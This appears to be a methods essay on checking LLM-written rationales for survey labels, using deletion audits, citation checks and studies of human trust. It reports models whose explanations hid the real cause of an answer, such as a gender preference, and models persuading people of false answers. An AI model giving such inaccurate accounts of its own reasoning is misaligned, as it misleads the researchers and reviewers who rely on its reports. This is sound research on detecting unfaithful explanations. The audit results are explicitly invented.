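The rationale needs to be faithful only if it is used to explain the label. Suppose the model had responded only to the word "mugged", and the remark about the park had made no difference. The rationale would be false as an account of the computation, but a person could still check the answer for the remark, and the rationale would still be an example of what the model writes. Even a perfectly faithful rationale would not show whether residents would give the same reason, because it would describe only the model.

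### Explaining the label

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unsound explanations, which credit something that had no effect on the answer, from incomplete ones, which leave out something that did. If only the word "mugged" affected the answer, the rationale about the park is unsound because it credits the park and incomplete because it omits "mugged".

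An example from work by Katie Matton and colleagues shows how an explanation can be incomplete. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders but kept the ages and personalities the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age but never gave gender as a reason.

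The best evidence that explanations are informative comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted how each model would judge a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. The researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

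For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% removes a fifth of the errors, a gain of 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, which suggests some privileged access.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

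Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. On these questions, Gemma 4 12B's explanations made predictions worse (a gain of −0.19), and the estimate for Qwen3.5-9B was slightly negative but compatible with zero. Explanations can therefore help on average but mislead when the real cause of an answer is one that models tend not to mention.

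None of these experiments tested rationales for labels in a social science dataset. Such rationales are probably also informative on average and sometimes badly wrong, but a researcher would have to measure how often that happens on their own task.

To remedy this, Luo and colleagues also propose deleting everything the explanation doesn't credit and asking the model again. This raised the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanations credited from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. The remedy makes sense for hiring, where gender shouldn't count. It would suit the survey less well, because it would delete the mugging, which is relevant evidence, and the new answer would replace the original label rather than explain it.

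### Finding passages to check

When a rationale quotes a passage, a person can look it up and decide whether it supports the label. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) compared the evidence a model cited for its verdicts with the evidence people had marked. People had also marked most of what the model cited (precision 0.83), but the model missed most of what they had marked (recall 0.35). By these figures, a reader could start with the cited passages but would need the whole text to find most of the evidence.

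Citations are also better for catching false alarms than misses. If the model wrongly labels someone "not worried", there may be no passage for it to cite, and a reviewer who checks only citations won't find the error. The survey researcher would still need to read a random sample of answers with that label.

*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes a careful way to use rationales. For each code that the model had applied, a reviewer checked 60 passages, judging each only by its content and the code's definition. The reviewer used the rationale to locate the relevant words and, if the label was wrong, to classify the error. This revealed that the model repeatedly made the mistake of applying a code to passages that discussed a criterion without using it to evaluate anything.

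The reviewer had still read the rationale, and the paper acknowledges that this could have influenced the judgement. Judging the text before reading the rationale is safer, though it saves less time.

A citation that leads nowhere is useful too, because it can expose a memory shortcut such as GPT-5.6 Luna's label for Sheryl Crow.

### Studying rationales as text

Some researchers study models' rationales without treating them as a record of computation. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers said in maths lessons, for example as pressing a student for reasoning, and give a short rationale for each label they applied. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the rationale's wording alone whether the label was correct.

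The method reached an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Rationales for wrong labels were about five times as likely as those for correct labels to contain hedging words such as "might" and "could". The method needs only a stable relationship between wording and errors, which the researchers could check against expert labels, and they explicitly don't assume that the rationales are faithful.

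The score may be somewhat too high. All four models labelled the same lessons, and the researchers split the rationales at random, so the classifier had probably trained on other rationales about some of the remarks it was tested on. A researcher using this method on the neighbourhood survey would have to retrain and retest the classifier, since hedging may not signal errors in the same way there.

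*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' moral explanations by stage of moral development. Most explanations were at the highest stages, whereas most human adults are at the fourth, and some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. These findings describe the text of the explanations, so they hold whether or not the explanations are faithful. Showing that a model reasons at a high stage would require evidence about how it reached its choices.

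### Standing in for people's reasons

*Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that researchers who use a language model to simulate survey respondents should ask it for reasons as well as answers. Open-ended answers can reveal attitudes that a fixed list of options would miss, and the reasons let researchers check whether a simulated respondent is plausible and consistent. But a consistent respondent may still be unlike anyone in the population, so researchers also need to compare its reasons with those of real people.

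In several such comparisons, the reasons differed:

- *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked how drone operators should handle people's data. Among the human answers, 29.6% asked for deletion, compared with 11.1% of the models' answers. A typical model answer covered four themes and a typical human answer one, but the models' answers resembled each other more.
- *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared reasons for preferring one design or piece of advertising copy over another. The models' justifications differed from people's whether or not they preferred the same option, and often read like general design guidelines.
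- *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared moral judgements. In one case involving a toll booth and a stolen car, people and models all rejected an excuse. Most people rejected it as irrelevant to the duty in question, while the models called the case morally wrong.

The moral and design studies show that a model can match people's answers without matching their reasons. A researcher therefore can't validate simulated reasons by showing that the simulated answers occur in the same proportions as people's answers. Models might do better on topics and populations these studies didn't cover, but researchers would have to collect people's reasons there to find out.

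### An audit that removes the cited passage

Researchers who want to use rationales to explain labels can test part of that claim without access to the model's activations. They delete the passage that the rationale cites and see whether the label changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight their evidence, turned this idea into two measures:

comprehensiveness = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the cited passage)

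sufficiency = P(label | full text) − P(label | cited passage alone)

If a model relied on the passage it gives as its rationale, removing that passage should greatly lower the probability of the model's original label, a drop called comprehensiveness. If the passage was enough for the label, keeping only the passage should leave that probability almost unchanged. When a model returns only labels, researchers can count how often the label changes instead.

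The count needs a comparison, because deleting anything makes a text shorter and perhaps odd. Suppose the survey researcher draws a random 200 answers that the model labelled "worried" and for which it cited a passage. The researcher makes two copies of each answer. One lacks the cited passage, and the other lacks a matched passage, which has about the same length and position but which the rationale didn't cite. The same model labels both copies in separate conversations, using the original prompt. It also labels the unchanged answer again, to show how often labels vary by chance. All the results below are invented:

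| Version of the answer | Labels that changed, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 3% |
| Without the matched passage | 24 | 12% |
| Without the cited passage | 124 | 62% |

Deleting the cited passage changed the label in 62% of the answers, and deleting the matched passage changed it in 12%. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42 to 58 points. This interval is based on paired results from 200 answers. In 108 of them, the label changed only when the cited passage was deleted, and in 8, only when the matched passage was. In the other 84, the label changed after both deletions or neither.

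In this invented case, the cited passages clearly influenced the labels more than the matched ones did. But this result applies to the rationales as a group. In 76 of the 200 answers, removing the cited passage did not change the label.

The choice of matched passages also affects what the comparison shows. If they are about buses and rent, almost any remark about safety will have more influence. A harder test is to remove an uncited passage that also bears on safety, such as the mugging. The researcher could also ask an assistant who hasn't seen the rationales to mark the passage most relevant to each label. If removing those passages changes as many labels as removing the cited ones, the rationales identify influential passages no better than the assistant does.

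*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a deletion test on a system that flags unsafe requests and cites the words responsible. In requests that the system had correctly flagged, removing all the cited words lowered the probability it gave to "unsafe" by 0.44 to 0.81, depending on the data. This is good evidence that the words mattered, but weaker evidence that the system has any special knowledge of its own decisions, since an outsider would also cite the dangerous part of a request.

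Comparing the model's citations with passages that people marked measures plausibility, so it can't replace this test. According to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), rationales that resemble human ones may not score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### What the audit misses

In the opening example, either the park or the mugging might be enough for the label. Removing one leaves the other, so the label stays the same and neither passage seems to matter. Passages can also work only in combination. Suppose another resident writes, "Groups of men stand outside the station after dark. I now take a taxi home." Neither sentence clearly expresses worry alone, but together they do. The table shows the labels that a model might give in each case:

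| Passages left in the answer | Park and mugging | Men and taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Worried | Worried |
| Only the first | Worried | Not worried |
| Only the second | Worried | Not worried |
| Neither | Not worried | Not worried |

The audit can be too harsh when evidence is redundant, since a rationale that cites only the park would fail even if the model had used that remark. It can also be too lenient when causes act together, since a rationale that cites only the taxi would pass although it leaves out the men.

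*TempShap* (2026) measured the effect of redundancy in a forecasting problem, using two equally noisy copies of the same signal. Removing the copies one at a time captured only about half of their joint contribution. Removing combinations of passages addresses this problem, but five passages have 32 possible combinations. A practical compromise is to remove the cited passage alone, then the next most likely source of the answer alone, then both together.

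Deletion also tests only where the evidence was, not how the model interpreted it. The model may have responded to the word "night" without representing anything like fear of crime. Deleting the whole remark would remove both the word and any suggestion of fear, so it couldn't distinguish these explanations. Rewriting the remark as "I avoid the park at night because the paths are muddy" would separate them better, since the resident still avoids the park at night but for a reason unrelated to crime. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar kind of rewriting for measures based on numerical representations of text, comparing a document with a version that keeps the topic but minimises any sign of the concept being measured. Using this to check rationales would extend the method.

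In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text as little as possible so that their own prediction would change. A successful edit shows that the model can anticipate its own response, but it doesn't identify the reason for the original prediction. For example, adding "but I feel perfectly safe here" might reverse the prediction regardless of what had caused it.

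Even when a label stays the same after every deletion, the reason may be unclear. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models may still predict a text's sentiment after every emotional word is removed. The explanation may have incorrectly identified those words as the basis for the prediction, or the model may have used them when they were present and guessed when they were missing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also notes that texts with missing words may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so its response to them may not show how it handled the original.

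Finally, the cause may lie outside the passages, for example in a name or in the wording of the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested models that judge summaries by keeping the summaries the same but changing the source labels, which said whether a language model or an older program had written them. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the source labels. The survey researcher could change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the suburb, and see whether the model's labels and rationales change.

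### Do rationales improve the work or only make it convincing?

The strongest argument for collecting rationales is that they can help researchers find faults in a codebook. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) examined a published codebook for reports of political violence in Pakistan. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 30% of the "other" cases in their sample as "assassination". The codebook turned out to allow that label whenever a body showed marks of violence, without clearly requiring that someone had singled out the victim. When the researchers clarified the entries for both labels, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on new reports.

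The researchers found the problem by reading a handful of documents for each common error and deciding whether the fault lay with the model, the codebook or the human label, or whether the concept's definition left the case unsettled. They treated the model's rationales only as supplementary information. Still, a rationale such as "a body was found with bullet wounds, so this is an assassination" would show a researcher which rule was faulty. This is an inference, since the study didn't compare reviews with and without rationales. The rationale wouldn't have to be faithful to help in this way, because the researcher can see that the codebook permits this reading whether or not the model followed it.

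Rationales could also help uncover human errors. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), the human coder had departed from the written definition in 66% of the model's apparent false positives in a set of Reddit posts, and in 96% of those in a set about sustainability.

However, people can find a wrong answer harder to reject when it comes with a good argument. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people hard science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the correct ones and, as the published figures imply, about 53% of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing for the answer, people accepted 75% and about 58%, respectively. With arguments for and against it, they accepted 68% and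 about 47%.

The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The results point that way, but each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so a rise from 53% to 58% could easily be chance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides better evidence of persuasion. Its models were very effective at persuading people about scientific questions even when arguing for false answers, and the preregistered tests did not find that they were more persuasive when arguing for true ones. People partly adjusted their trust when they learned which answers were correct. Someone reviewing survey labels rarely gets such feedback, so the problem might be worse there, though the study didn't test annotation.

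Labels suggested by a language model can distort a dataset even when they come without a rationale. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators received such suggestions for a subjective coding task. The label for decisions based on data, which was the rarest when people worked unaided, became almost five times as common with suggestions. Reviewing the suggestions didn't save time. It is an open question whether rationales would strengthen this effect or make annotators more critical.

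Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how a model reasons. In the same paper, they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Both positions make sense if they apply to different actions. A researcher can safely keep a label after confirming that the cited passage meets the codebook's definition, however the model chose it. But a researcher who rewrites a prompt because a rationale identifies a particular word as the cause of an error is assuming that the word did cause it.

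### What to report about rationales

Desai and colleagues recommend reporting the exact prompt, the model version, the text-generation settings and how researchers turned replies into labels. Researchers who use rationales should also report when the model wrote them and how they were checked.

The model version matters because some models' explanations are more reliable than others'. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the share of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The prompt also matters because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, asking for an explanation can change the answer. If a researcher has a model label 2,000 answers without rationales and later collects rationales with a different prompt, those rationales may not explain the original labels.

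A rationale can influence the label only if the model produces the rationale first. Tapwal and colleagues recommend having the model write notes with cited passages, locking the notes, and then having it score the texts from them. This made verdicts and explanations less sensitive to misleading labels, though a stable explanation can still be wrong. Researchers should also say whether the model reasoned before its visible reply. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of that reasoning, so the model may have chosen the label before writing the rationale printed above it.

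The description of the check should state which use it supports, how many cases people examined and whether they had seen the rationale before judging the text. For the invented audit, a methods section might read:

> We asked the model for a label, then a one-sentence rationale quoting the answer, using the prompt in the appendix. We used one fixed model version with its reasoning mode off. Two coders labelled 200 randomly chosen "worried" answers before seeing the rationales, then checked each quotation against the codebook. Removing the quoted passage changed 62% of the model's labels, compared with 12% when we removed a matched passage instead. We use the rationales to locate evidence, but do not treat any single rationale as the reason for the model's label.
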